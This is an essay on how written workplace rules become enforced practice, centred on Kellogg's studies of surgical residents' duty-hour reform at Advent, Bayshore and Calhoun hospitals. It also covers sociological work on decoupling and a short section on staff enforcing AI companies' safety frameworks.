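# Internal change agents: how staff turn written policies into enforced practice

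## Written policy, daily practice and the staff who connect them

Organizations often adopt a written rule and then carry on much as before. In July 2003, for example, a new regulation limited surgical residents in the United States (doctors in hands-on training after medical school) to 80 hours of work a week, down from the traditional 100 to 120. Hospital managers across the country set up programs to reduce the hours, but residents at many hospitals did not use them. *Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009) cites a study which found that in 2003–4 first-year residents kept within the limit in only 33 percent of general surgery programs, and that compliance in the rest was merely ceremonial.

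*Decoupling* is sociologists' term for a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and its members' daily practice. *Recoupling* occurs when the written policy starts to govern daily work, as it did at one of the two hospitals Kellogg observed. This usually requires someone inside the organization to invoke the policy, often against a boss or senior colleague who prefers the old way. An *internal change agent* is a member of an organization who uses its formal rules to change how colleagues work.

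### Why organizations keep rules they do not follow

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation of decoupling. Most earlier theorists followed Max Weber in treating an organization's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and procedures) as a tool for coordinating work. They thought formal structure spread because better-coordinated organizations won out. But field studies repeatedly found that members often broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. These findings raised the question of why every organization has so much formal structure when it does so little to control the work.

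Their answer was legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept the organization as properly run. Laws, courts, professional schools and public opinion come to treat certain offices and policies as the right way to run a hospital or a company. An organization looks prudent if it has them and negligent if it doesn't. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted whether or not the structure does any good. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign. Even if nobody enforces it, a building needs the sign to avoid a charge of negligence or, in the extreme case, closure by the state. Another is the econometric forecast, which reassures investors even if nobody in the firm reads or believes it. If the plan fails, the managers can point to the forecast as proof that they were careful.

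General rules do not always fit particular work. A government curriculum may not suit the students in the room, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Rules from different authorities also contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses other than decoupling and find a problem with each. An organization that refuses the rule loses the support that comes with it. One that conforms rigidly and shuts out the outside world soon cannot manage its dealings with it. One that openly admits the structure does not fit the work destroys the legitimacy the structure was there to provide, and one that promises reform concedes that its present arrangement is illegitimate. Decoupling avoids these problems because the organization keeps the structure on display while letting the people doing the work get on with it.

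In practice, managers delegate work to professionals and do not examine it closely. Goals become vague, data on results become hard to find, and inspection becomes ceremonial. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. The organization keeps working because of what Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence, in which people assume that their colleagues are competent and acting in good faith, and politely overlook signs to the contrary. Outsiders, including accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments, cooperate by accepting credentials and stated goals at face value.

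Enforcing a rule from inside an organization can conflict with the logic of confidence, because checking whether colleagues follow a policy breaks the assumption that they are acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect inspection to lower morale. A compliance officer who asks to see the records may intend a routine check, but the department's staff may well take it as an accusation. The people who resist her are not necessarily cynics. On this account their good faith is real, since members who keep up the official picture also commit themselves to making the work behind it succeed. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling is good or bad overall.

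Their paper is theoretical, with six propositions and a list of studies that might test them. They expect decoupling to be rarer where customers can easily judge the product, and more common where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, research units and government bureaucracies. But a general theory of legitimacy explains less well why organizations under similar pressure respond differently. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed large US corporations that came under outside pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that someone was keeping their managers in check. Many announced programs to buy back their own stock. Some went on to buy it, while at others the program stayed largely symbolic.

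### Vague laws and the staff who interpret them

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when the rule comes from a legislature. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. In a 1992 paper, Edelman identified three features of such laws that leave employers to work out compliance for themselves. *Organizations and Law*, Talking About Organizations' notes to a podcast on her work, lists them as ambiguous terms, constraints on procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers cannot be sure what would satisfy such a law, but they can show that they are paying attention to it, for example by opening an equal opportunity office or setting up a grievance procedure. Edelman called these offices and procedures *symbolic structures* because of what they display to outsiders,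 however much or little they change inside the organization.

An employer's guess about what the law requires can become the legal standard. Other organizations copy a structure that survives legal challenge. According to Talking About Organizations' account of a later paper by Edelman and two colleagues, courts may come to treat the mere presence of a grievance procedure as evidence that the employer made a reasonable effort, although some courts held employers liable anyway. Edelman (2016) titled a chapter of her book on the subject "Legal Deference to Symbolic Compliance".

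Staff did much of this guessing. In *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, Kelly and Dobbin trace how employers in the 1970s hired antidiscrimination specialists to design their programs. They attribute the hiring to active federal enforcement combined with unclear terms of compliance, so weak enforcement alone cannot explain it. Employers have little reason to hire specialists if they have nothing to fear from the government, and less need of them if they know exactly what the government wants. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, affirmative action turned into diversity management rather than simply disappearing.

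Part of the explanation may lie in how managers defended such offices. Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *Strength of a Weak State*, found that new personnel departments appeared first in organizations exposed to government scrutiny, and that middle managers soon stopped describing them as a way to comply with regulation and instead presented them as a cost-effective way to run a business. This changed the offices' purpose and gave them a reason to exist that did not depend on the federal government.

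*Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (Edelman, Erlanger and Lande, 1991) examines how that change plays out in daily work, using interviews with the people who handled such complaints inside organizations. The handlers tried to resolve each complaint quickly and to the satisfaction of the person who brought it, whatever its legal merit. This benefited employees because a handler could fix a problem for which no court would give a remedy. Employees also had poor odds in court. By one count that the paper cites, plaintiffs won only 21 percent of job discrimination cases in federal district courts between 1978 and 1985. But the handlers did not apply legal standards and tended not to declare publicly what counted as discrimination, so a settled case gave the next employee nothing to cite. Edelman and colleagues conclude that in-house handling tends to undermine legal rights even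 while it helps individuals. Their evidence is what the handlers said about their own work, which is a better guide to how they understood the job than to how complainants fared.

### A policy nobody follows and a policy that does not work

The complaint procedure can fail in two different ways, which Bromley and Powell (2012) name in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*.

When a company's handbook sets out a procedure for reporting discrimination but hardly anyone uses it, there is a *policy–practice gap*, which is what "decoupling" ordinarily means. Such gaps appear to be common. Kellogg cites research in which employers had defined sexual harassment broadly and set up ways to report it, but women who were harassed rarely reported it. Edelman and colleagues cite an older survey in which only 29 percent of people who said they had faced discrimination at work took any action, inside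 or outside the company.

Now suppose that employees do use the procedure. Handlers follow every step, complaints close within weeks, and the people who complained say they are satisfied. But discrimination continues at the same rate, because each case ends in a private arrangement, such as a transfer, and the manager responsible learns nothing. Bromley and Powell call this a *means–ends gap*, in which people follow a policy but it does not achieve its purpose.

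From their review of existing research, they argue that the means–ends gap has become the more common and more consequential of the two. Pressure for accountability has grown, so organizations increasingly carry out their policies, even those with an unclear connection to any result. These organizations then try to monitor and evaluate activities that nobody knows how to evaluate. Their internal structures become more complex, one reform follows another, and they divert resources from their core goals.

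The two gaps call for different work from a change agent. To close a policy–practice gap, the agent has to get colleagues to obey the rule or use it. With a means–ends gap, more obedience will not help, and the rule itself needs changing. An agent can secure compliance after a long struggle and then find that the rule was bad, or that it was never going to achieve much on its own.

### Who the change agents are

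A rule that protects employees does little until someone invokes it, and the employees it protects often have reason to keep quiet. Kellogg summarizes the research with a formula from legal sociology, in which a person who wants to use a right has to name what happened as unfair, blame someone for it and claim a remedy. Line managers can block any of these steps. They can play down the law so that the practice no longer looks like discrimination, attribute the complaint to a personality clash or the employee's own failings, or let people believe that complaining will bring retaliation or achieve nothing. Spending money does not necessarily help. When US employers responded to workplace safety regulation by hiring safety engineers and paying for safety programs, workers often still did not report hazards to managers.

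Internal change agents press their colleagues to follow a written policy. Some are line staff, such as a senior surgeon who supports a limit on junior doctors' hours and tells them to go home. Line staff do the work that the rule governs, so they see breaches that a regulator's inspector would miss on an occasional visit. Unlike the regulator, they cannot fine anybody, and the colleagues they correct share their shifts and may write their evaluations. Whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, usually an authority or a journalist outside the organization, whereas the surgeon handles the dispute inside the hospital and has to keep working there.

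Other change agents are specialists whom the organization hires to run the reform, such as equal opportunity officers, safety engineers and compliance staff. Many of them work in an *oversight function*, a unit or officer whose job is to check that others keep the rules. They resemble regulators more than other change agents do, but a regulator answers to a government, while the specialist answers to an employer that pays her, sets her remit and usually wrote the procedure she administers. Edelman and colleagues point out that an employer hearing a discrimination complaint is in effect both the adjudicator and a potential party to the dispute, and the complaint handler is its employee. A whistleblower generally goes around her superiors, whereas the specialist's job is to report breaches to them. They can accept her report and still do nothing about the breach.

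Some employees also campaign without a mandate, such as engineers who circulate a petition asking their company to follow its own published principles. Their influence comes from their numbers and the company's need for their labor, since they lack a regulator's legal powers and a compliance officer's access to the files. A campaign can become whistleblowing once somebody sends documents to a reporter. Until then, the campaigners are still trying to get management to act, which whistleblowers who go outside the company have often given up on. People also move between these roles. For example, a specialist whose reports go unread may sign a petition, and later resign and talk to a regulator.

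### Safety frameworks at AI companies

An AI developer's *safety framework* is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The capabilities might include help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and the responses might include tighter security, restricted access or holding the model back. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks leave much to judgment. Someone has to decide whether an ambiguous test result means that a model has crossed a threshold, whether a safeguard is adequate, and whether the testers' doubts justify a delay that will cost money. Even where the law requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, outsiders will tend to learn of these decisions after the company has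 made them. Edelman's account of vague law therefore applies fairly well, but staff are in a weaker position here because an AI company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas Congress wrote the Civil Rights Act. Enforcement falls first to people inside the company: the researchers who run the tests, the safety staff, whose formal powers differ from company to company, and the executives who approve the release.

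A junior doctor can quote the limit on working hours to a surgeon, and a safety researcher can quote the company's safety framework to an executive who wants to release a product. The superior may give way or ignore them, and they may lose their career over it. When does a rule give a subordinate *leverage*, the ability to change a decision?

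## Surgical residents' hours at two hospitals: how one changed and the other did not

At both hospitals that Kellogg studied, the heads of surgery wanted residents to work shorter hours and told everyone so. First-year residents at one hospital used the new rule to change how their seniors worked, while those at the other tried, got into trouble and stopped. Kellogg attributes the difference mainly to where sympathetic residents of different ranks could sit down and talk.

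### A rule with a number in it

Pressure to limit residents' hours went back to the 1980s, when Libby Zion, a college freshman, died at New York Hospital after a resident who had worked for 19 hours gave her the wrong medication. *Challenging Operations* (Kellogg, 2005), a dissertation from the same fieldwork, recounts how Zion's father, a New York Times reporter, campaigned on the danger of tired doctors. New York State passed its own limits (Whang, Mello and colleagues, *Implementing Resident Work Hour Limitations*, 2003). By 2002 a coalition of activists had petitioned the federal workplace safety agency, and a congressman had introduced a bill. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits residency programs, then wrote a national rule to head off legislation.

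The 80-hour limit applied to a resident's average week. *A work in progress* (Croasdale, 2006) gives the other main terms: no more than 30 hours straight on call in the hospital, and no more than one night in three on call. The 80-hour limit was clearer than the antidiscrimination law of the 1970s, which left employers to guess what it required. The accreditor could also withdraw a hospital's accreditation, a penalty that directors feared. It threatened to do this to Yale in May 2002, after inspectors found that residents there were not working within the earlier rules.

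### Two hospitals and the evening sign-out

Kellogg calls the two hospitals Advent and Bayshore. Both were urban teaching hospitals in the same region, with 43 and 41 surgical residents on the services she followed. They organized the work in much the same way, and both had full accreditation in every year for which she found data. Each started its program in July 2002, a year before the rule took effect. Kellogg observed the hospitals for 15 months, from April 2002 to June 2003, and spent at least 20 hours a week at each for the first eight months. The MIT News profile *A different operating procedure* describes her in scrubs, watching the shift changes between 6 and 11 p.m.

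Most of what happened at the two hospitals depended on rank. First-year surgical residents are called interns, those in their second to fourth years are seniors, and fifth-year residents are chiefs. Each chief runs a small team on a service such as vascular surgery. Staff surgeons, who have finished their training, bring in the patients and teach residents in the operating room. The directors of surgery run the residency program but have little say over staff surgeons' daily work.

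Interns had traditionally worked from 4 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, plus two nights on call from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., for a total of nearly 120 hours. Chiefs and seniors worked six 13-hour days and two nights, or about 100 hours. To bring everyone down to 80 hours, the directors at each hospital set up a night team, the *night float*, and found three residents for it by ending rotations elsewhere. One position covered complex emergencies. A senior filled the second for a whole rotation, working six nights a week. A pool of seniors shared the third, each working one or two nights a week.

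At both hospitals, the program's night float took over most of the residents' call nights with little trouble, because residents had always traded places on the call schedule. Each resident's share fell from two nights a week to one a month. For interns, this removed the 14 hours a week on call and left the 102 hours of daytime work. Bayshore's interns dropped from about 120 hours a week to about 100, though they still came in at 4 a.m. and left at 9 p.m.

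The other 20 hours had to come out of the working day. Six 13-hour days, from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., make 78 hours. But interns came in at 4 to collect patient data before morning rounds, and they stayed until 9 to finish routine work, such as admitting new patients and checking on people after surgery. An intern could go home at 7 only by leaving some of this work for the night float at *sign-out*, the conversation in which the day team turns its patients over to whoever is covering the night. Interns had never done that. Before the new program, they told the on-call resident which patients were very sick, and the on-call resident handled emergencies and left the rest for the morning. Now an intern had to hand routine work to the night float, who was usually a senior, and in surgery juniors did not ask seniors to do such things.

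### Who wanted the change and who did not

The directors wanted the change because they could lose their accreditation and thought long hours were driving good medical students away from surgery. Staff surgeons had little to gain. Their own hours stayed the same, and they expected to spend more time explaining patients' care to more people.

Many chiefs and seniors objected to the program even though it cut their own week from 100 hours to 80. They were happy to spend fewer nights on call, but they opposed the handoff. Residents called routine work "scut", and one reward of becoming a senior was no longer having to do it. The seniors had done this work as interns and thought the new interns should do it too. Many also admired the "iron man" surgeon, who is always in the hospital and trusts no one else with his patients.

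Defenders also had medical reasons. They believed that one doctor should follow a patient from surgery until discharge, since details get lost when patients pass between doctors, and that residents learn surgery by being present when a patient gets worse. In the dissertation, one chief tells Kellogg about a very ill patient with a perforation who needed an intensive care bed. The intern, who expected to leave at 6, was collecting numbers for rounds when she should have been arranging the patient's care. The chief had some reason to think that telling interns they could go home on time led to such lapses.

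Some of the reformers among the chiefs and seniors enjoyed looking after patients on the wards as well as operating on them. Others were training in general surgery before moving to another specialty. Many of the women wanted more time for life outside the hospital, as did some men whose partners expected them to do their share at home. Kellogg interviewed residents privately before the programs began and sorted them into reformers and defenders based on what they told her. She found 12 reformers above the rank of intern at Advent and 11 at Bayshore. She counted the interns separately, 20 at Advent and 23 at Bayshore, as the people the change was meant to benefit.

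Reformers made up a larger share of the chiefs and seniors at Bayshore (11 of 17) than at Advent (12 of 28). Three of Bayshore's five chiefs were reformers, compared with two of the six Kellogg counted at Advent. Women, who were generally more open to shorter hours, made up 39 percent of the residents at Bayshore and 26 percent at Advent. In June 2002, Bayshore was therefore probably the more likely of the two hospitals to change.

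### Ten months of handoffs and retaliation

In July 2002 interns at both hospitals started to hand off work, but defenders soon stopped them. The dissertation gives figures for one hospital, which it calls ACADEMIC. This is evidently Advent, since some of the same residents' remarks appear in both works. In the first month, interns there tried to hand off work in 57 percent of the sign-outs Kellogg observed and succeeded in 29 percent. Even chiefs who disliked handoffs went along with them at first, but they withdrew their support after about a month, when they saw interns treating 6 p.m. as the end of their responsibility for a patient.

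Defenders then discouraged handoffs by telling other seniors and the staff surgeons that interns who handed off work were weak. Several staff surgeons admitted to Kellogg that they spent less time teaching such interns in the operating room. Interns' further training and jobs depended on the staff surgeons' good opinion. Those who stayed late got interesting cases, were forgiven minor mistakes and were included in the practical jokes. Over the next three months or so, Advent's interns attempted a handoff in only 14 percent of sign-outs and completed none.

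Reformers kept talking among themselves over lunch, in hallways and in the call rooms where residents rest at night. Sociologists who study social movements call such places *free spaces*, small settings where people can talk out of their opponents' sight. The black churches of the civil rights movement are a standard example. Reformers swapped stories about standing up to "old school" colleagues and worked on their arguments. One senior at Advent had found an old journal article in which staff surgeons complained that residents would not learn enough if they stopped being on call every second night.

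Until then, the reformer chiefs had not told the directors that the program was failing, and the directors had no good way to find out for themselves. At both hospitals, the directors had put the chiefs in charge of the program and followed its progress by asking them how it was going. They did not require time sheets because the accreditor could have demanded to see them during a site visit, and the directors wanted to work out the new system before creating records an inspector could follow. As a result, directors who sincerely wanted the change knew about as little as managers who would rather not know. No record showed when an intern had stayed until 9 p.m., and most of the chiefs who reported to Advent's directors were defenders.

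After several months the reformer chiefs complained, and the directors at both hospitals restated the rule. One of Advent's directors emailed all the residents that the night team should find the day residents on arrival, take over whatever work was left and walk them to the door. A director also told interns at lunch, "This is bigger than your puny sense of pride." The directors' backing had some effect. According to Kellogg's dissertation, interns attempted handoffs in 61 percent of sign-outs over the next six months and completed them in 39 percent. The interns who responded were mainly those leaving for other specialties at the end of the year, whom the staff surgeons could harm least. Most of those staying in general surgery held back, and one explained that he had a reputation to build for the next seven years.

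Many handoffs failed because of what Kellogg calls "dropped balls", when a defender on the night team took a task from an intern and then "forgot" to do it. If the task was a pre-op (the tests and paperwork needed before surgery), the operation might be delayed. Most lapses were minor, such as a scan that nobody checked, but they caused trouble for staff surgeons, who had so far only grumbled about the program. Defender chiefs blamed the interns for not doing the work themselves. Reformer chiefs gave the directors the names of night residents who were breaking the rule. The directors asked around informally, which angered the night residents but did not stop them.

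By about December 2002, both hospitals had reached this point, and reformers at each proposed the same remedy. The general surgery services already had an intern working as a "day float", who provided extra help during the day. The reformers suggested moving this intern to nights to replace the pool of seniors who came in once or twice a week and felt little commitment to the team. Staff surgeons at both hospitals refused because they did not want to lose the daytime help.

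Bayshore's reformers made no further progress. One of their chiefs began to wonder whether handoffs were impossible in surgery. The interns stopped attempting them, so the staff surgeons no longer had cause to complain that the night team forgot handed-off tasks.

At Advent the interns kept handing off work and the night seniors kept leaving it undone. Reformer chiefs told the directors that handoffs went smoothly whenever the chief, the senior and the night resident on a team were all willing to do routine work. Ten and a half months after the program began, which would be around mid-May 2003, the staff surgeons gave in and let the day intern move to nights. Some of the chiefs who had called handoffs dangerous now found that patients were fine. One said interns could learn to put in chest tubes the following year.

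Kellogg tracked 101 sign-outs. She saw 56 herself, and residents described the other 45 to her shortly afterwards. Before the programs began, interns handed off routine work in none of the 20 sign-outs she tracked at Advent and none of the 16 at Bayshore. After each hospital had settled into a steady pattern, interns handed off work in 32 of 35 sign-outs (91 percent) at Advent and none of 30 at Bayshore.

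Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large. It is less clear how long the change lasted. Kellogg's fieldwork ended in June 2003, before the national rule took effect, so the figure for Advent can cover only the first six weeks or so after the surgeons gave in. No one measured the hours, either. Her estimate that Advent's interns came down to 80 hours a week is based on interviews, and she warns that it is somewhat idealized.

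### A meeting without the defenders

Reformers at both hospitals had free spaces, such as lunch tables and call rooms, so these alone cannot explain the different results. Kellogg argues that Advent also had *relational spaces*. Like other free spaces, these keep defenders out (isolation) and let reformers talk about more than the task at hand (interaction), but they also bring together reformers from every position that has to change (inclusion). A handoff requires an intern to offer the work, a night resident to take it and a chief who will not punish the intern when something goes wrong. Interns who meet only among themselves can encourage one another, but they cannot settle what the night resident will do.

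At Advent, reformers found this space in afternoon rounds, a routine early-evening meeting where each team went over the day's work on its patients. Only the team attended, usually in a conference room or quiet corner. The senior and the intern were present, and the night resident usually joined for part of the meeting. The hospital had assigned residents to teams at random before the year began, so in some months a team had no defenders. In Kellogg's table of assignments, this was true of 15 of the 48 monthly teams (four services over twelve months), although on two of the services the night resident changed from night to night and could still be a defender.

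Bayshore also had teams without defenders, but they held afternoon rounds in the residents' lounge, where colleagues from other teams sat working at the computers. They discussed only the patients. Usually just the chief or the senior met with the intern, and the night resident did not attend. Advent's lounge had a television and no computers, and residents thought of it as a place to relax. Where each hospital put its computers may have affected who could speak freely.

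Kellogg saw the same small problem at both hospitals. An intern who arrives at 6 a.m. has no time to write progress notes in the patients' charts before going to the operating room. At afternoon rounds at Advent, a night resident offered to write the notes overnight but said he would not get to them on very busy nights. The chief agreed and added that the intern could write them later in the day after those nights. At Bayshore, a night resident made the same offer to an intern without the rest of the team present. One night she did not get to the notes. The intern tried to write them during a conference, finished at the end of the day and blamed himself. The chief also blamed him, without asking what had happened.

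Kellogg identifies three things that Advent's reformers gained from these meetings. *Relational efficacy* is their confidence that people in other positions will do their share of the new work. They built it by finding and solving problems together. For example, one intern got a nurse's call about a patient he had never heard of, because a senior had admitted the patient while the intern was operating. The team agreed that whoever admitted a patient would email everyone the details. *Relational identity* is a new understanding of how each position should treat the others. Chiefs went from being "commanders" to "coaches", and interns from "beasts of burden" to "rookies". *Relational frames* are shared reasons why the new arrangement is fair. When a senior mentioned that night residents were complaining about the extra work, the chief answered that the night float was there so interns could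 leave. The night resident said in front of the intern that taking the work was her job.

One intern felt bad about handing off work at the start of the year but changed his mind after working with a few helpful chiefs and night residents. "I'm just sticking by the rules," he told Kellogg. The written rule had not changed, but he now knew which of his superiors would back him if he relied on it.

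To compare the hospitals, Kellogg coded her notes on meetings among reformers. The table gives the percentage of meetings in which she found each kind of talk or behavior.

| What reformers did | Lunch tables and call rooms, Advent (83 meetings) | Lunch tables and call rooms, Bayshore (66) | Afternoon rounds, Advent (31) | Afternoon rounds, Bayshore (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told stories about defying defenders | 27 | 32 | 26 | 0 |
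| Talked about "us" and "them" | 77 | 83 | 81 | 0 |
| Called the traditional practice unfair | 35 | 42 | 29 | 0 |
| Efficacy: identified problems together | 0 | 0 | 61 | 0 |
| Efficacy: negotiated solutions together | 0 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Identity: used new language and manners with one another | 0 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Identity: offered help across ranks | 0 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Frames: justified new tasks or roles | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
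| Frames: backed up a justification in front of the team | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

The first three rows are good evidence that Bayshore did not fail for lack of solidarity. Its reformers complained about the defenders over lunch slightly more often than Advent's reformers did.

The zeros lower in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Kellogg writes that she sometimes heard Bayshore's reformers identify problems and even discuss solutions in free spaces, but the table includes none of this. She seems to have counted only discussions that involved the whole team, and Bayshore's teams never met as a whole. If so, the zeros only reflect the lack of such meetings and are not independent evidence that this lack was why Bayshore failed.

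Kellogg thinks that when staff are divided, reformers first need to meet without the defenders instead of planning the change with them from the start, because juniors will not suggest new ways of working in front of people who can punish them for it. An intern at Advent told her that you would be crazy to propose changes in front of the whole group.

### Did the new staffing do the work?

Handoffs became routine at Advent only after an intern replaced the pool of seniors on the night team. Perhaps the new staffing caused the change, and the conversations at afternoon rounds had little to do with it.

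Kellogg treats the staffing as something the reformers won, and the comparison with Bayshore supports her. Reformers at both hospitals asked for it, and staff surgeons at both refused. The surgeons gave in only at Advent, where interns went on handing off work for five more months. The interns could keep this up because their chiefs played down small mishaps and could point to teams on which handoffs already worked.

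But the staffing seems to have increased handoffs a lot by itself once it was in place. In the six months before, when the reformers were organized and had the directors' support, interns completed handoffs in 39 percent of the sign-outs that Kellogg reports in the dissertation. Afterwards they did so in 91 percent. Interns could now hand work to another intern instead of asking a superior to take it. One general surgery intern described the night intern as his equivalent and thought it fair to leave him the unpleasant work. The chiefs who had opposed handoffs did not have to give up much either, since they had always said that routine work was intern work and an intern was now doing it.

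In the 2009 article, the reformer chiefs propose the new staffing, but in the dissertation chiefs from both camps propose it, because the staff surgeons were pressing all of them to deal with the missed tasks and the directors would not bring back the old schedule. In that version, the result looks more like a settlement than a victory, since the interns got a shorter day and most of the seniors got out of doing intern work.

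Staffing explains only part of the change. A senior still worked on the night team six nights a week, and that senior also began to accept handoffs. Residents gave Kellogg two main reasons. The chiefs and surgeons who used to object now supported handoffs, and a single senior who kept dropping tasks would have stood out next to an intern who did them.

So the new staffing was probably one of the steps by which mobilization succeeded. The reformers forced it on the surgeons, and it then removed the hardest part of their request. Neither hospital put an intern on the night team from the start. If the directors had done so in July 2002, the interns might have needed much less courage and afternoon rounds might have mattered much less.

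### What else could explain the difference

Advent's residency program was in the top tier nationally and Bayshore's was in the middle, and breaking with tradition may be safer for a prestigious program. Kellogg replies that if status or culture were responsible, reformers at Advent would also have attempted change in afternoon rounds on mixed teams, and she did not see them do so. Her reply is a good answer about when reformers dared to speak up, but the hospital's standing could still partly explain why Advent's surgeons eventually gave in.

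Residents' meeting habits were also part of each hospital's culture. A few months before the programs began, a community hospital put residents from Advent and Bayshore on the same teams. The Bayshore residents complained that the Advent residents "rounded all day long", and the Advent residents called them slackers. After an outcry, the old schedule soon returned. Residents who insist on meeting every evening may differ in other ways from residents who try to avoid it, such as how much they rely on one another. A comparison of two hospitals can't separate the effect of the meetings from the effects of the habits that went with them.

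Kellogg also observed the residents, sorted them into camps and coded the meetings herself, and she reports no check by a second coder. She sorted the residents before the programs started, so she could not have based the labels on the outcome. A bigger worry is that she saw much less of Bayshore in the second half of the study. After November 2002 she decided that its sign-out practice was stable, and cut her time there from 20 hours a week or more to about five. By her own dates, the fight over dropped balls was just reaching its decisive stage. She therefore closely watched Advent's reformers hold out, but had far fewer chances to see why Bayshore's gave up.

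Kellogg acknowledges that Advent's reformers may have had better social skills or stronger ties to their superiors, and that she cannot tell how much the directors' support mattered, because both hospitals had it. She also allows that relational spaces may be only one of several ways for reformers to organize across ranks. Because she developed her explanation by comparing these two hospitals, they cannot also be used to test it. A third hospital, which Kellogg (2012) calls Calhoun in *Making the Cut*, comes closer to a test. Reformers there organized across lines of status, in slightly greater numbers than at Advent, and still lost.

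## How surgeons who opposed the limit fought it, and what the limit achieved nationally

*Making the Cut* leaves out Bayshore and compares Calhoun with Advent, where handoffs became routine. Both were elite teaching hospitals in the same urban area, and both set up a night float. Calhoun started a year after Advent, in July 2003, when the national rule took effect. Kellogg interviewed chiefs and interns at each hospital before the program began and again at the end of the year. She counted 13 reformers among the 16 residents at Calhoun and 10 among the 14 at Advent. More than half of the reformers at each hospital were interns.

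The year began at Calhoun much as it had at Advent. Defenders soon stopped the handoffs, and interns tried again after reformers had met on teams without defenders. Kellogg thinks the second attempt offended the defenders more than the first. An intern who handed off work in July might not have known what surgeons expected of her, but later in the year she did, so the chiefs took handoffs as disloyalty.

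### Calling the men weak

Surgeons who opposed the limit at both hospitals responded with what Kellogg calls *status-based countertactics*, using differences in status among the reformers to divide them. The reformers included men and women, and men had higher status in a profession that admired the "iron man".

The defenders first described the new practices as feminine. One chief at Calhoun put on a high female voice to imitate a resident offering to help an intern leave on time. Others said the limit had made residents "soft".

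They then applied the label to the men who supported the change, calling them "wusses", "part-timers" and "girls". One defender mocked an intern who had left at the end of his shift to go to a picnic. A woman at Calhoun noticed that the old-school chiefs ridiculed men, but not women, for leaving on time.

Finally, the defenders rewarded men who came back to their side and excluded those who did not. At Advent, they stopped inviting persistent male reformers to the gym. A male intern who ignored the new rules got to remove a patient's spleen, an operation residents normally do in their third or fourth year.

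Surgeons who opposed the limit singled out the male reformers because these men still benefited from the belief that men make better surgeons, and could keep that advantage by dropping the reform. The female reformers would be shut out of the boys' club whether or not they dropped it.

At Advent, the men put up with the insults, and by the end of the year all 14 residents were using the new practices, including the four chiefs who had opposed them. At Calhoun, the two male chiefs who had supported the reform abandoned it, and then all five male interns did too. One of those two chiefs, who had been the reform's most vocal male supporter, voted with the three female chiefs on a teaching award, then emailed all the chiefs to say that he had changed his vote so that the women would not win.

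Several male interns at Calhoun told Kellogg that the night float could have handled almost all the work they stayed late to do. They did paperwork in the hospital to keep their reputations as "strong" residents.

### Why the men gave way at Calhoun

Kellogg's explanation is that the men at Calhoun felt threatened before the program began. By chance, three of Calhoun's eight chiefs that year were women, compared with one of seven at Advent. The women at Calhoun also behaved more like high-status men. They wore the men's surgical caps, gave their interns nicknames and told staff surgeons to move over in the operating room, whereas the women at Advent wore the "shower caps" that nurses wore. Men losing the privileges that set them apart had more reason to prove they belonged with the other men. All seven male reformers at Calhoun told Kellogg they worried about seeming feminine, while none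 of the six at Advent did.

At Advent, the male reformer chiefs stayed in the alliance, so male interns could hand off work and still have the approval of senior men. Unfinished tasks piled up until the defender chiefs, who had to answer to the staff surgeons for that work, accepted the handoffs.

The strongest evidence for this account is how Calhoun's interns behaved under different chiefs. The three female interns handed off work when their chief was a woman and stopped when their chief was a man, as they might if they feared punishment. The male interns stopped handing off work under both, and came in on Saturdays after a female chief had told them to stay home. Fear of their current chief cannot explain this, although fear of the next one might, since interns changed teams often. This evidence comes from only eight interns.

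The evidence about the men's worries is weaker. Kellogg gathered much of it at the end of the year, after the reformers had won at Advent and lost at Calhoun. By then, men on the winning side had less reason to dwell on their doubts. She also acknowledges that defenders at Calhoun may have used the insults more aggressively, a difference that interviews cannot measure well.

The threat of inspection may also have mattered. The accreditor had scheduled a visit to Advent for the year of its program, but Calhoun was not due for review for several years. Kellogg argues that Calhoun was under greater pressure because the rule was already in force. That seems doubtful, since a hospital may worry more about a scheduled visit than about a rule that nobody will check for years. The article also does not discuss the intern who joined Advent's night team and made handoffs much easier. Status probably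 helped to split the reformers at Calhoun, but it may not be the main reason the two hospitals had such different outcomes.

If Kellogg is right, the women at Calhoun might have kept their allies by acting less like rivals, but many reformers want to change this kind of hierarchy. She expects opponents to use the same tactic wherever a reform undermines the way high-status people prove their ability and the new practice resembles the work of a lower-status group. For example, colleagues may call doctors "business types" for adopting standardized treatment plans based on statistical evidence.

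### Arguments are not enough without staffing and protection

Junior staff often put up with a practice even when they have good arguments against it. In *Hot Lights and Cold Steel*, Kellogg (2011) compares an elite teaching hospital she observed in the early 2000s with published studies of two similar hospitals, one from the 1970s and one from the 1990s. She concludes that juniors need two sets of tools to change a practice significantly.

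*Cultural tools*, such as frames, identities and tactics, help reformers see the practice as unfair and themselves as a group that can oppose it. The surgical reformers' claim that residents learn better when they are rested is a frame. "Surgeons with a life", as some of them called themselves, is an identity. Continuing to hand off work after a chief has objected is a tactic.

*Political tools* get colleagues to do their share and protect the people who press for change. Kellogg lists staffing, accountability and evaluation systems:

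- **Staffing.** Advent put an intern on the night team, so day interns could hand work to an equal.
- **Accountability.** The neurosurgery program at the University of Florida required residents to turn in weekly time cards. According to ACGME, the accrediting council, the department caught a few residents falsifying them and warned of severe consequences.
- **Evaluation.** A hospital could stop surgeons from marking interns down for leaving on time, a fear that held back many of Advent's future surgeons.

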